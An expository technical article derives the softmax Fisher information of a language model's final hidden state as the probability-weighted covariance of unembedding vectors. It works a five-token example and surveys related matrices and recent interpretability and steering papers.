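# Softmax Fisher information at the final layer: the covariance of unembedding vectors

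## How a hidden state becomes a next-token distribution

The softmax Fisher information of a language model is a matrix that measures how strongly the model's next-token prediction responds to a small change in the final hidden state, the last vector the network computes. At the final layer, this matrix is simply the covariance of the unembedding vectors, the vectors the model stores for its tokens, with each token weighted by its current probability. People who interpret or steer language models use it to estimate how much an intervention on a hidden state will change the model's predictions. For example, in *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build on this matrix to look for the change that shifts one feature of the output, such as the tense of a verb, while disturbing the remaining predictions least.

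### From hidden state to logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each of the model's layers updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position in the text. The next-token prediction depends only on the last layer's hidden state at the last position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that state has 4,096 numbers, and the unembedding matrix applied to it has 128,256 rows, one per token (Xu, 2026, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*).

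Nearly all current models have a normalisation layer between the last layer and the unembedding matrix. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the common variant, RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates. This fixes the state's length at √d in d dimensions (64 for Llama-3.1-8B). A learned gain then multiplies each coordinate separately, and some models also add a learned bias vector. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling.

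The context vector λ is the normalised vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies. Finlayson and colleagues call this vector the "final hidden state", while Xu uses that phrase for the state before normalisation. The difference matters when changing the state, because a change made before normalisation also alters the number by which the layer divides, so its effect on everything downstream is not linear. Xu holds that number at its original value to get a linear map, then repeats the measurements with the number recomputed as a check. Changes made directly to λ don't require this step.

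It has a different drawback. Normalised states lie on a sphere, which the gain stretches into an ellipsoid, and a nudged vector λ + δ will usually sit slightly off that surface. The formulas work for any vector, but it is unclear whether any text would produce this one, and that concern grows with δ.

The model multiplies λ by the unembedding matrix, whose row for token y is the unembedding vector γ_y, a list of numbers as long as λ. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product λ·γ_y, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 128,256 logits come from the same 4,096 numbers, so changing λ cannot move them all independently.

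Some models also add a bias to each token's logit, a constant that is the same in every context. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this term. The bias affects the probabilities but not how much a logit changes when λ changes, and the formulas below omit it.

### The softmax and the log-normaliser

Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and probabilities have to be positive and sum to one. The softmax gets from one to the other by exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write the result in a form that keeps the division inside the exponent:

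p_λ(y) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′).

A(λ) is the log-normaliser, a single number for each context vector. Subtracting it from every logit makes the probabilities add up to one.

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities does not involve A(λ) at all, since it cancels:

log [p_λ(y) / p_λ(y′)] = λ·γ_y − λ·γ_y′ = λ·(γ_y − γ_y′).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens. It equals the difference of their logits and is linear in λ, unlike the probabilities.

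A toy model with five tokens and two-dimensional unembedding vectors is small enough to check by hand. The horizontal coordinate separates "king" from "queen", the vertical coordinate separates lower-case from capitalised words, and a neutral token, "the", is in the middle. The context vector is λ = (−2, −2).

| Token | γ_y | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
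| queen | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| King | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| Queen | (1, 1) | −4 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| the | (½, ½) | −2 | 0.135 | 0.095 |

The exponentials add up to 1.424, so A(λ) = log 1.424 ≈ 0.354, and "king" gets probability exp(0 − 0.354) ≈ 0.702. The log-odds are −2 both for "queen" against "king" and for "Queen" against "King", because the unembedding vectors in each pair differ by the same vector, (1, 0). The literature on these models calls such a shared difference a concept direction.

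Adding the same vector c to all five unembedding vectors does not change the probabilities. Each logit λ·γ_y becomes λ·γ_y + λ·c, so the logits and the log-normaliser A(λ) all rise by λ·c, which cancels. With c = (−½, −½), λ·c is 2, the logits become 2, 0, 0, −2 and 0, A(λ) becomes 2.354, and the probabilities are exactly those in the table. The prediction depends only on the differences between unembedding vectors, not on the position of the origin, so having the vector (0, 0) does not make "king" a special token.

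### How far apart two predictions are

To say how much a prediction has changed, one needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average, over tokens drawn from p, of the logarithm of the token's probability under p divided by its probability under q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

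Xu has a convenient sentence for trying it out: "She poured the milk into the", after which a model might hesitate between "cup" and "glass". Suppose it gives each a probability of 0.5, and a nudge to λ makes that 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020 nats.

The nudge has moved the log-odds from 0 to log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Raising the "cup" logit by 0.405, lowering the "glass" logit by 0.405, or splitting the change between them would each have the same effect.

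KL divergence generally depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) is 0.511 nats, while the reverse is 0.368. For the smaller change, the two directions almost agree, at 0.0204 and 0.0201. Grosse (2013) explains in *Fisher information* that both directions have the same second derivative at the point where the distributions coincide, so the divergence is approximately symmetric for nearby distributions. That second derivative is the Fisher information, which Grosse treats as a local measure of how far a distribution moves when its parameters change slightly in a given direction. In a language model's last step, the parameters are the coordinates of λ.

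In the two-dimensional example, moving the context vector by δ = (½, 0), from (−2, −2) to (−1.5, −2), raises the logits of "queen" and "Queen" by ½ and that of "the" by ¼, and leaves those of "king" and "King" unchanged. The new probabilities are 0.640 for "king", 0.143 for "queen", 0.087 for "King", 0.019 for "Queen" and 0.111 for "the". The KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is 0.0149 nats.

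The log-odds of "king" against "King" have not changed, but both words have lost probability to the other three tokens. Park and colleagues use almost the same example to argue against judging an intervention by logit differences alone. Moving along a gender direction may change the logit difference between "king" and "queen" but not the one between "king" and "King", and the probabilities can still shift a good deal because the logits of the remaining tokens change. They propose instead to treat two context vectors as close when they produce similar predictions.

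### Spread, length and angle

The effect of a nudge on the prediction has to do with how the unembedding vectors are spread out, because a nudge that raises all logits equally has no effect. The standard description of spread is the covariance, and it depends on how much weight each token gets. Given a distribution p over tokens, the mean of the unembedding vectors is the weighted average

μ = Σ_y p(y) γ_y,

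and their covariance is the matrix

Cov_p(γ) = Σ_y p(y) (γ_y − μ)(γ_y − μ)ᵀ = E_p[γγᵀ] − μμᵀ.

Wang and colleagues use the second form, the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The diagonal entries of the matrix are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries show whether two coordinates tend to be large together. For any vector v, vᵀ Cov_p(γ) v is the variance of the dot products v·γ_y, which equals the variance of the unembedding vectors along the direction of v times the squared length of v.

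Under the probabilities in the table, the mean is (0.155, 0.155), close to "king", which has most of the probability. The variance is 0.107 in each coordinate, and their covariance is 0.012, slightly positive because "Queen" and "the" are high on both axes. Adding a constant vector c to every γ_y would move the mean by c but leave the covariance unchanged, as it should, because the shift doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

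The weights change with the context. At λ = (−6, −2), "king" and "King" together have 98 per cent of the probability, and both have a horizontal coordinate of 0. The horizontal variance therefore drops from 0.107 to 0.006, even though the five vectors stay the same.

An inner product defines lengths and angles in a vector space. It takes two vectors u and v and returns a number ⟨u, v⟩. It must be symmetric and linear in each vector, and the product of any nonzero vector with itself must be positive. The length of v is √⟨v, v⟩, the cosine of the angle between u and v is ⟨u, v⟩ divided by the product of their lengths, and the vectors are orthogonal when ⟨u, v⟩ = 0. Every inner product on d-dimensional vectors has the form uᵀMv for some symmetric matrix M. The identity matrix gives the ordinary Euclidean inner product. In two dimensions, if M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,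 the length of a horizontal vector is twice its Euclidean length.

The gain in the normalisation layer is a good reason to doubt that the Euclidean rule comes with the model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) moves the gain from the hidden state onto the rows of the unembedding matrix. The logits stay the same, because a dot product is the same whichever factor the gain multiplies, but the Euclidean lengths of the unembedding vectors and the angles between them change. In the plane, for example, doubling the horizontal coordinate of every token and halving that of λ would put "king" and "queen" twice as far apart without changing any probability.

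Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that cosine similarity and projection, two of the most common operations in work on hidden states, presuppose an inner product. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change the next-token distribution, so they define their causal inner product on differences between unembedding vectors. It uses a single matrix for all contexts.

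How much the prediction changes when λ moves by a small δ depends on where λ starts. In the toy model, the nudge (½, 0) changes the prediction by 0.0149 nats at (−2, −2) but by 0.0009 nats at (−6, −2), about seventeen times less. The horizontal variance is lower by roughly the same factor, because the KL divergence is, to second order in δ, half the variance of the logit changes under the current prediction. A rule with one fixed matrix gives (½, 0) the same length in both places, so it cannot be right for both.

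## Deriving the covariance formula from the KL divergence

The KL divergence between the predictions at λ and at λ + δ has an exact expression in terms of the log-normaliser A. The second derivative of A is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the prediction at λ, and it gives the second-order approximation to the divergence.

### An exact formula for the divergence

Start from the logarithm of the softmax, log p_λ(y) = λ·γ_y − A(λ). At the nudged context vector the same formula gives log p_λ+δ(y) = λ·γ_y + δ·γ_y − A(λ+δ). The term λ·γ_y appears in both, so the log-ratio is

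log [p_λ(y) / p_λ+δ(y)] = A(λ+δ) − A(λ) − δ·γ_y.

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over tokens drawn from p_λ. Only the last term depends on the token, and its average is δ·μ, where μ is the mean unembedding vector under p_λ. So

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = A(λ+δ) − A(λ) − μ·δ.

The vector μ is also the gradient of A. Since A(λ) is the logarithm of Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y), the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives

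∇A(λ) = Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y) γ_y / Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′) = Σ_y p_λ(y) γ_y = μ.

Putting the two together,

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = A(λ+δ) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)·δ.

The identity is exact for any δ. Its right-hand side is the Bregman divergence of A, which is the gap at λ + δ between A and its tangent plane at λ. Because a KL divergence is never negative, A never lies below any of its tangent planes, so A is convex. Park and colleagues take the identity as the starting point of their geometry. *JuDi* (2026), a paper on speculative decoding, gives a line-by-line proof with the logits in place of λ.

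In the five-token example, take δ = (0.1, 0). The log-normaliser rises from 0.35370 to 0.36978. The tangent plane at λ = (−2, −2) has slope 0.1554 in the horizontal direction, so it rises to 0.36923. The gap of 0.00055 nats is the KL divergence.

### The second derivative

For a small δ, a Taylor expansion of A around λ reads

A(λ+δ) = A(λ) + ∇A(λ)·δ + ½ δᵀ ∇²A(λ) δ + terms of third order,

where ∇²A is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. The exact identity subtracts the constant and the linear term, so what remains of the KL divergence is half the quadratic form in ∇²A.

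To find ∇²A, differentiate the mean μ = Σ_y p_λ(y) γ_y once more. The unembedding vectors are constants and only the probabilities move. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and ∇ log p_λ(y) = γ_y − ∇A(λ) = γ_y − μ. Therefore ∇p_λ(y) = p_λ(y)(γ_y − μ): a token gains probability when λ moves in a direction in which its unembedding vector lies beyond the mean, and loses it otherwise. Substituting,

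∇²A(λ) = Σ_y p_λ(y) γ_y (γ_y − μ)ᵀ = E[γγᵀ] − μμᵀ = F(λ),

with the average E over tokens drawn from p_λ. This is the covariance matrix, and the result is

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = ½ δᵀ F(λ) δ + terms of third order in δ.

This proves the earlier statement that, to second order, the divergence is half the variance of the logit changes δ·γ_y, with y drawn from the current predicted distribution. The formula is accurate only for steps δ small enough that the third-order remainder is negligible.

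The expansion has no linear term because the divergence is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and its gradient vanishes. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Jacobian Scopes*, where they wanted to find which words of a prompt drive a prediction. The usual technique is to take a gradient, but the gradient of the change in the whole distribution is exactly zero at δ = 0, so the quadratic term is the first one that carries any information.

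F also has a first-order meaning. As the derivative of μ, it gives the shift in the mean unembedding vector: a small step δ moves μ by about Fδ. (Park and colleagues treat μ as a second set of coordinates for the prediction and build a steering method on it.)

### Working the example

At λ = (−2, −2), the variances and covariance computed earlier give, to four decimal places,

F = [0.1075, 0.0125; 0.0125, 0.1075],

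where the semicolon separates the rows. For δ = (0.1, 0) only the upper-left entry counts, and the quadratic value is ½ × 0.1² × 0.1075 = 0.000537 nats. The exact divergence is 0.000548, so the approximation is two per cent too low.

The mean moves from (0.1554, 0.1554) to (0.1665, 0.1566), while Fδ predicts (0.1661, 0.1566). The mean moves slightly upwards even though the step is horizontal, because "Queen" and "the" both gain probability and both lie above the mean.

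The off-diagonal entry matters when both components of a step are nonzero. The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00120 nats for the step (0.1, 0.1) and 0.00095 nats for (0.1, −0.1), though the two steps have the same Euclidean length. The first step, towards "Queen", changes the logits of "Queen", "the", "queen" and "King". The second raises the logit of "queen", lowers that of "King" and leaves the other three unchanged.

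We can evaluate a single step δ without building F. One multiplication by the unembedding matrix gives the logit changes δ·γ_y, and we then compute their variance under the current probabilities.

### The score

Statistics textbooks usually define Fisher information as the covariance of the score, without mentioning the KL divergence. The score is the gradient of an outcome's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and the covariance is taken over outcomes drawn from the model's own distribution. Grosse quotes this definition and finds it "a bit mysterious".

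For a softmax, the derivation above gives the score in this definition as ∇ log p_λ(y) = γ_y − μ. Its mean under p_λ is zero because μ is the mean of γ_y, so its covariance is Σ_y p_λ(y)(γ_y − μ)(γ_y − μ)ᵀ, which is F(λ) again. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* proves the formula this way.

The score form is a sum with one term per token, so it shows which tokens a context's F comes from:

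| Token | Probability | Score γ_y − μ | Contribution to the horizontal variance | Contribution to the off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.702 | (−0.155, −0.155) | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| queen | 0.095 | (0.845, −0.155) | 0.0678 | −0.0125 |
| King | 0.095 | (−0.155, 0.845) | 0.0023 | −0.0125 |
| Queen | 0.013 | (0.845, 0.845) | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| the | 0.095 | (0.345, 0.345) | 0.0113 | 0.0113 |

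The token "queen" supplies 63 per cent of the horizontal variance with under 10 per cent of the probability. The most likely token, "king", contributes little because it lies close to the mean. The capitalized token "Queen" lies as far from the mean horizontally as "queen" but is too improbable to contribute much.

### The chain rule

A third derivation starts from the vector of logits z = Uλ, where U is the unembedding matrix with rows γ_y. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) computes the Fisher information with z as the parameter. If the sampled token is y, the score is e_y − p, where e_y is the one-hot vector for y and p is the vector of probabilities. The covariance of this score, diag(p) − ppᵀ, is the Fisher information. Their method estimates how much each part of a prompt influences an output, and they checked its mathematical claims in the proof assistant Lean.

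A step δ in λ changes the logits by Uδ exactly, because the map from λ to z is linear. Putting Uδ into the quadratic form for the logits gives

F(λ) = Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) U.

Multiplying this out gives Σ_y p(y) γ_y γ_yᵀ − μμᵀ, which is again the covariance. The matrix in the middle has diagonal entries p(y)(1 − p(y)) and off-diagonal entries −p(y)p(y′). The off-diagonal entries are negative because tokens compete for probability, so any that goes to one token has to come from the others. For "king" and "queen" in the example, the diagonal entries are 0.209 and 0.086, and the off-diagonal entry is −0.067.

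The sandwich form is compact, but computing it literally is wasteful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the middle matrix would have 128,256 × 128,256 entries (over 16 billion), whereas F has 4,096 × 4,096 (under 17 million). The expanded form gives F without building the large matrix.

By the same argument, if J is the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to some earlier vector in the network, the chain rule gives JᵀFJ as the Fisher information for that vector. Liu and colleagues use this for the embeddings of the prompt, and Wang and colleagues use it for the middle layers. J takes a lot of computation in those cases, but at the final layer it is the identity.

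### The reverse direction, and other divergences

Swapping λ and λ + δ in the exact identity gives the reverse divergence:

KL(p_λ+δ ‖ p_λ) = A(λ) − A(λ+δ) + ∇A(λ+δ)·δ.

Expanding A(λ+δ) around λ contributes −∇A(λ)·δ − ½ δᵀFδ. Expanding ∇A(λ+δ), where the derivative of ∇A is F, contributes ∇A(λ)·δ + δᵀFδ. The linear terms cancel, leaving ½ δᵀFδ. *JuDi* needs the formula in this direction because its divergence runs from the larger model's prediction to the draft's, with the drafting model's logits as the base point and the larger model's as the perturbed ones. In the five-token example, the reverse divergence is 0.000560 nats and the forward divergence is 0.000548. The quadratic form, which is the same in both directions, gives 0.000537.

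The squared Hellinger divergence, one minus the sum over tokens of √(p(y)q(y)), also leads to F. Jukić and Titov (2026) train a model with it in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, and point out that near agreement it induces the same local geometry as KL up to scale. The scale factor is a quarter. For δ = (0.1, 0), the Hellinger divergence is 0.000138, almost exactly a quarter of the KL value. The two divergences differ by more than scale when the predictions overlap little, and Jukić and Titov chose Hellinger for its behaviour there. A reader who distrusts KL as a measure of change can therefore still use F for small steps, but not necessarily for large ones.

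### Bias terms and temperature

A bias b_y appears in a token's logit at both λ and λ + δ and cancels from the difference, so the derivation is unchanged. *Latent Semantic Manifolds*, *JuDi* and Štorek and colleagues all include the bias and reach the same matrix. The bias does change p, though, and therefore the weights in the covariance. Adding 2 to the logit of "queen" makes it as likely as "king" and raises the horizontal variance from 0.107 to 0.235. Computing F for a model with biases therefore requires probabilities from the logits that include them.

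Temperature enters differently. Sampling at temperature T means dividing every logit by T before the softmax, which amounts to replacing each γ_y by γ_y/T. The Fisher information for λ becomes

(1/T²) × the covariance of γ under the prediction at temperature T.

The two changes can have opposite effects on the Fisher information. At T = 2 the example's distribution flattens, the probability of "king" drops from 0.70 to 0.45, and the horizontal variance rises from 0.107 to 0.172. But the factor of a quarter reduces the Fisher information to 0.043, so a step of fixed size changes the flatter distribution less than the original.

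The length of λ, written β, works like an inverse temperature, since doubling λ doubles every logit. Liu and colleagues use this to study a model's confidence. They show that as β grows with the direction of λ fixed, the entropy of the prediction (its average −log p) falls at a rate of β uᵀFu, where u is the unit vector along λ and uᵀFu is the variance of the logits that u would give. In the example, uᵀFu is 0.120 and β is 2.83, so making λ longer by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.034 nats. The variance uᵀFu therefore determines both the KL divergence caused by a small step along λ and, together with β, the rate at which the model becomes more certain.

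### Matrices with the same name

Several other matrices go by "Fisher", and authors do not always keep them apart.

The best-known Fisher matrix is that of the model's weights. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines it as the covariance of the gradient of the model's log-likelihood, with the cases sampled from the model's own distribution. This is the same definition as for F(λ), but the parameters are the weights, so the matrix has a row and a column for each weight. Natural-gradient training multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix, so that the size of an update reflects its effect on the predictions. For a large language model, the matrix is too large to form or invert, so Jukić and Titov use a layer-by-layer approximation.

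The Fisher matrix of the weights is related to F(λ) by the chain rule. Weights below the unembedding matrix affect the prediction only through λ, so for a single context their block of the matrix is JᵀF(λ)J, where J is the derivative of λ with respect to those weights. The block for the unembedding weights comes from varying those weights while holding the hidden state fixed, the reverse of F(λ). Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II*, derived this block for a recurrent network with a softmax output, in which each entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ multiplies a product of two coordinates of the hidden state.

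The name of the empirical Fisher matrix is more misleading. This matrix also averages products of gradients, but it takes each gradient at the token that came next in the data, whereas the definition requires tokens sampled from the model. In the five-token example, if the text continues with "queen", the product of the score with itself has 0.713 in its upper-left entry, nearly seven times the correct 0.107. If the text continues with "king", the entry is 0.024, less than a quarter of the correct value. Averaging over many occurrences of the same context recovers F only if the next tokens occur in the proportions the model predicts.

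Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher matrix does not in general capture second-order information, and that the conditions under which it approaches the true one are unlikely to hold in practice. They write about optimisation, but the argument also applies to hidden states, because the problem comes from using the observed tokens instead of tokens drawn from the model's prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) defines the hidden-state Fisher information correctly, with tokens from the model's prediction, but then computes the covariance of loss gradients at the true next tokens and calls the span of its leading eigenvectors the Fisher subspace. At an intermediate layer, the empirical version has the advantage of needing only one gradient per example. This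 does not justify using it at the final layer, where the average over the model's own tokens is a finite sum whose every term is known.

### The Hessian of the loss

Of the matrices that share the name, only the Hessian of the loss with respect to λ is the same matrix as F(λ). The training loss for a correct token y is −log p_λ(y) = A(λ) − λ·γ_y. The second term is linear in λ, so its second derivative is zero and the Hessian is ∇²A(λ) = F(λ). The Hessian therefore doesn't depend on the correct token, although the loss and its gradient, μ − γ_y, do. In the example, the loss is 0.354 nats if the correct token is "king" and 4.354 if it is "Queen", but the Hessian is the same.

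Grosse lists another standard form of the Fisher information, the expected negative Hessian of the log-probability. For a softmax, the Hessian with respect to λ is the same for every outcome, so the expectation can be dropped. Ollivier makes the same observation about the logits and concludes that, for the output weights, the natural gradient with learning rate 1 coincides with Newton's method, which uses exact second derivatives.

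The loss and the KL divergence have the same curvature, but they are not interchangeable because the loss also has a slope. For the earlier step (0.1, 0), with "queen" as the correct token, the slope lowers the loss by 0.0845 nats and the curvature raises it by 0.0005. The KL divergence is the average change in loss over tokens drawn from the current prediction, and the slopes cancel exactly in that average.

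Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, saw the same thing in trained transformers. They perturbed intermediate hidden states on ordinary text and tried to predict the effect from a linear term, a Fisher quadratic term, and their sum. For the loss on the true next token, the linear term did about as well as the sum, and the quadratic term alone did much worse. For the KL divergence from the model's unperturbed prediction, the quadratic term worked well at moderate step sizes. F therefore indicates how much a prediction changes, but not how much worse it becomes.

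Away from the final layer, even the Hessians are no longer equal. Mudarisov and colleagues write the Hessian of the loss at an earlier layer as the pulled-back Fisher matrix plus a residual of size at most M√(2ε), where ε is the loss and M bounds the curvature of the map from that layer to the logits. The residual is small where the model predicts well and can be large elsewhere. The map from λ to the logits is linear, so M is zero and the residual vanishes. For a state taken just before the last normalisation, the residual need not vanish, because the normalisation is nonlinear.

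### Where the formula comes from

In 1945, Rao used Fisher information to measure distances between probability distributions. Amari developed the idea into what became information geometry, and in 1998 applied it to neural networks with the natural gradient. The covariance formula is a textbook property of exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions. These families take the form exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)), possibly with an extra fixed weight for each outcome. In every such family, the first derivative of A is the mean of γ_y and the second is its covariance. The softmax over a vocabulary is an exponential family with λ as the natural parameter, γ_y as the sufficient statistic, and the bias, if there is one, supplying the fixed weight.

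The extension to hidden units in neural networks also predates current language models. Ollivier's *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) set out several ways to measure changes inside a feedforward network by their effect on its output, with less computation than the natural gradient requires. The companion paper, on recurrent networks that predict sequences of symbols, works out the softmax case. There, the squared size of a change in one hidden unit's activity is the change squared times the variance of that unit's output weights under the current prediction, and this variance is a diagonal entry of F.

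The algebra was not new, as Ollivier's papers show, though *Latent Semantic Manifolds* presents the explicit matrix, as a metric on the hidden states of language models, as new to its author's knowledge. The papers of 2025 and 2026 mostly add uses for it. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, carries the Fisher–Rao metric, the usual name for the distance that Fisher information defines, back to the final hidden state to describe how sensitive a prediction is. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies the formula to a softmax policy, with the policy's parameters in place of λ and a feature vector for each prompt and response in place of γ_y. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) uses the matrix to describe gradient noise. When a model learns from sampled tokens, the gradient has covariance Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J, and averaging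 over N independent tokens divides that covariance by N.

| Work | Date | Vector that changes | How it reaches the matrix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | July 2025 | final hidden state | Fisher–Rao metric carried back from the prediction | theory of next-token generation |
| *JuDi* | January 2026 | logits | second derivative of A | deciding which drafted tokens to accept |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | final hidden state, then prompt embeddings | chain rule | finding the input tokens behind a prediction |
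| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | March 2026 | hidden state | score | distances between hidden states |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | final hidden state, then middle layers | covariance of the unembedding vectors | steering |
| Štorek and colleagues | June 2026 | logits, then prompt embeddings | score, then chain rule | tracing the influence of untrusted text |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | September 2026 | hidden states at every layer | Hessian of the loss | compressing models |

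These formulas also depend on whether the state is taken before or after the last normalisation. Liu and colleagues work with λ, the state after it, so the formula with U on both sides is complete. *Hidden-State Privacy* starts from the state before the normalisation, and the Fisher matrix for that state needs the derivative of the normalisation as an extra factor on each side of F.

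## Directions the covariance measures and directions it misses

The quadratic form δᵀF(λ)δ can be large for one step δ and almost zero for another of the same length. Writing it as a sum over pairs of tokens shows which steps make it large.

### A sum over pairs of tokens

To second order, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes δ·γ_y. A variance has a second formula that leaves out the mean. If X and X′ are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of (X − X′)² is 2E[X²] − 2(E[X])², which is twice the variance of X. Taking X = δ·γ_y, with y drawn from p_λ and p_y short for p_λ(y), gives

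δᵀF(λ)δ = ½ Σ_y Σ_y′ p_y p_y′ (δ·(γ_y − γ_y′))².

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so the factor ½ corrects for counting each pair of different tokens twice. The quantity in brackets is the change in the log-odds of y against y′. The quadratic form is therefore a sum of squared log-odds changes, each weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities.

In the five-token example, a horizontal step changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "Queen" against "King" by the same amount. The lower-case pair has weight 0.702 × 0.095 and contributes 0.0667 to the horizontal variance of 0.1075. The capitalised pair has weight 0.095 × 0.013 and contributes 0.0012, about one per cent of that variance.

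When only two tokens have non-negligible probability, the sum has one term. For "She poured the milk into the", with "cup" and "glass" at 0.5 each, the weight of that term is ¼. A log-odds change of 0.405 then gives a divergence of about ½ × ¼ × 0.405² ≈ 0.0205 nats, and the exact value is 0.0204.

The covariance gives substantial weight only to log-odds changes between tokens, or groups of tokens, that are likely. Two tokens with probability 0.001 each have a pair weight of one in a million. But a hundred such tokens together hold a tenth of the probability, and each of them also forms pairs with the likely tokens. A step that raises all hundred logits by s relative to the rest therefore has variance 0.1 × 0.9 × s². Discarding the tail of a prediction can lose a direction with substantial variance, even when no single token in the tail contributes much.

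### Rank and confidence

Suppose that k tokens have probability 1/k each and all the others have exactly zero. Then

F = (1/k) Σ (γ_y − μ)(γ_y − μ)ᵀ,

with one term for each of the k tokens. The vectors γ_y − μ add up to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most k − 1 dimensions. The rank of F is at most k − 1. It can be lower: "king", "the" and "Queen" lie on one line in the example, so a prediction split equally among those three would give a matrix of rank 1. Unequal probabilities don't change the argument, since the weighted sum Σ p_y(γ_y − μ) is always zero.

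F also shrinks as the model becomes confident. Let y* be the most likely token and ε the total probability of all the others. The mean squared distance of a set of numbers from a fixed point is smallest when that point is their mean, so measuring from γ_y* instead gives an upper bound on the variance:

δᵀFδ ≤ Σ_y p_y (δ·(γ_y − γ_y*))² ≤ ε R² ‖δ‖²,

where R is the largest distance from γ_y* to any other unembedding vector. As ε goes to zero, so does F, in every direction. At λ = (−6, −6), "king" has probability 0.993 and the horizontal variance is 0.0031, 35 times less than at (−2, −2).

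The eigenvalues of F have an upper bound that holds in every context, but no positive lower bound. Zhang shows that the largest eigenvalue never exceeds half the squared spectral norm of the unembedding matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. The ½ arises because the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most ½, which it reaches when two tokens each have probability ½. In the example, the bound is 1.75. Subtracting (½, ½) from every unembedding vector leaves F unchanged and lowers the bound to 0.5. The largest eigenvalue at (−2, −2) is 0.120.

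### Exactly null and nearly null directions

The rank k − 1 describes a limit that no softmax reaches, because a softmax gives every token positive probability. Every pair of tokens in the vocabulary therefore has positive weight in the pairwise sum, so the sum is zero only if δ·(γ_y − γ_y′) = 0 for every pair. A step δ with this property changes all the logits by the same amount and leaves the prediction unchanged, however long the step is.

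This condition does not involve λ, so a direction that is exactly null in one context is exactly null in all of them. The rank of F is therefore the same in every context and equals the dimension of the space spanned by the differences between unembedding vectors. That dimension is at most the smaller of d and the vocabulary size minus one. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* and Zhang both state this upper bound, and Zhang points out that it does not imply any null directions. With 128,256 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, F has full rank unless all the vectors lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace. In practice, one should expect many tiny eigenvalues and few or no zeros.

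F is a Riemannian metric only if it has no exactly null directions. A Riemannian metric assigns an inner product to every point of a space, and F defines one only if it is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. If F has a null direction n, the context vectors λ and λ + n are different points at distance zero. Whether a direction is exactly null doesn't depend on λ, so F is positive definite either at every context vector or at none.

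A null direction n would also prevent Park and colleagues from using the mean unembedding vector μ as a second set of coordinates, because λ and λ + n would have the same μ. Their inverse map from μ to λ therefore requires the log-normaliser A to be strictly convex. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* treats the hidden states as lying on a lower-dimensional surface, so it only needs F to be positive definite along that surface.

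Computing the covariance can introduce null directions that the exact matrix does not have. Half-precision arithmetic rounds a probability below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Truncation has a larger effect, because keeping only the K most likely tokens and renormalising gives a matrix of rank at most K − 1. With K = 1,000 and d = 4,096, its null space has at least 3,097 dimensions, although the full matrix may have no null directions.

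### "Father" and "uncle"

Park and colleagues illustrate good steering with the prompt "He is my". A change from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Consider a narrower context that predicts only "father" and "uncle", with probabilities p and 1 − p. Then

F = p(1 − p) d dᵀ, where d = γ_father − γ_uncle.

The range of F, the set of vectors Fδ can produce, is the line spanned by d. The direction from "father" to "mother" is outside this range unless it is parallel to d. There is little reason to expect this, because gender and the kind of relative are different attributes.

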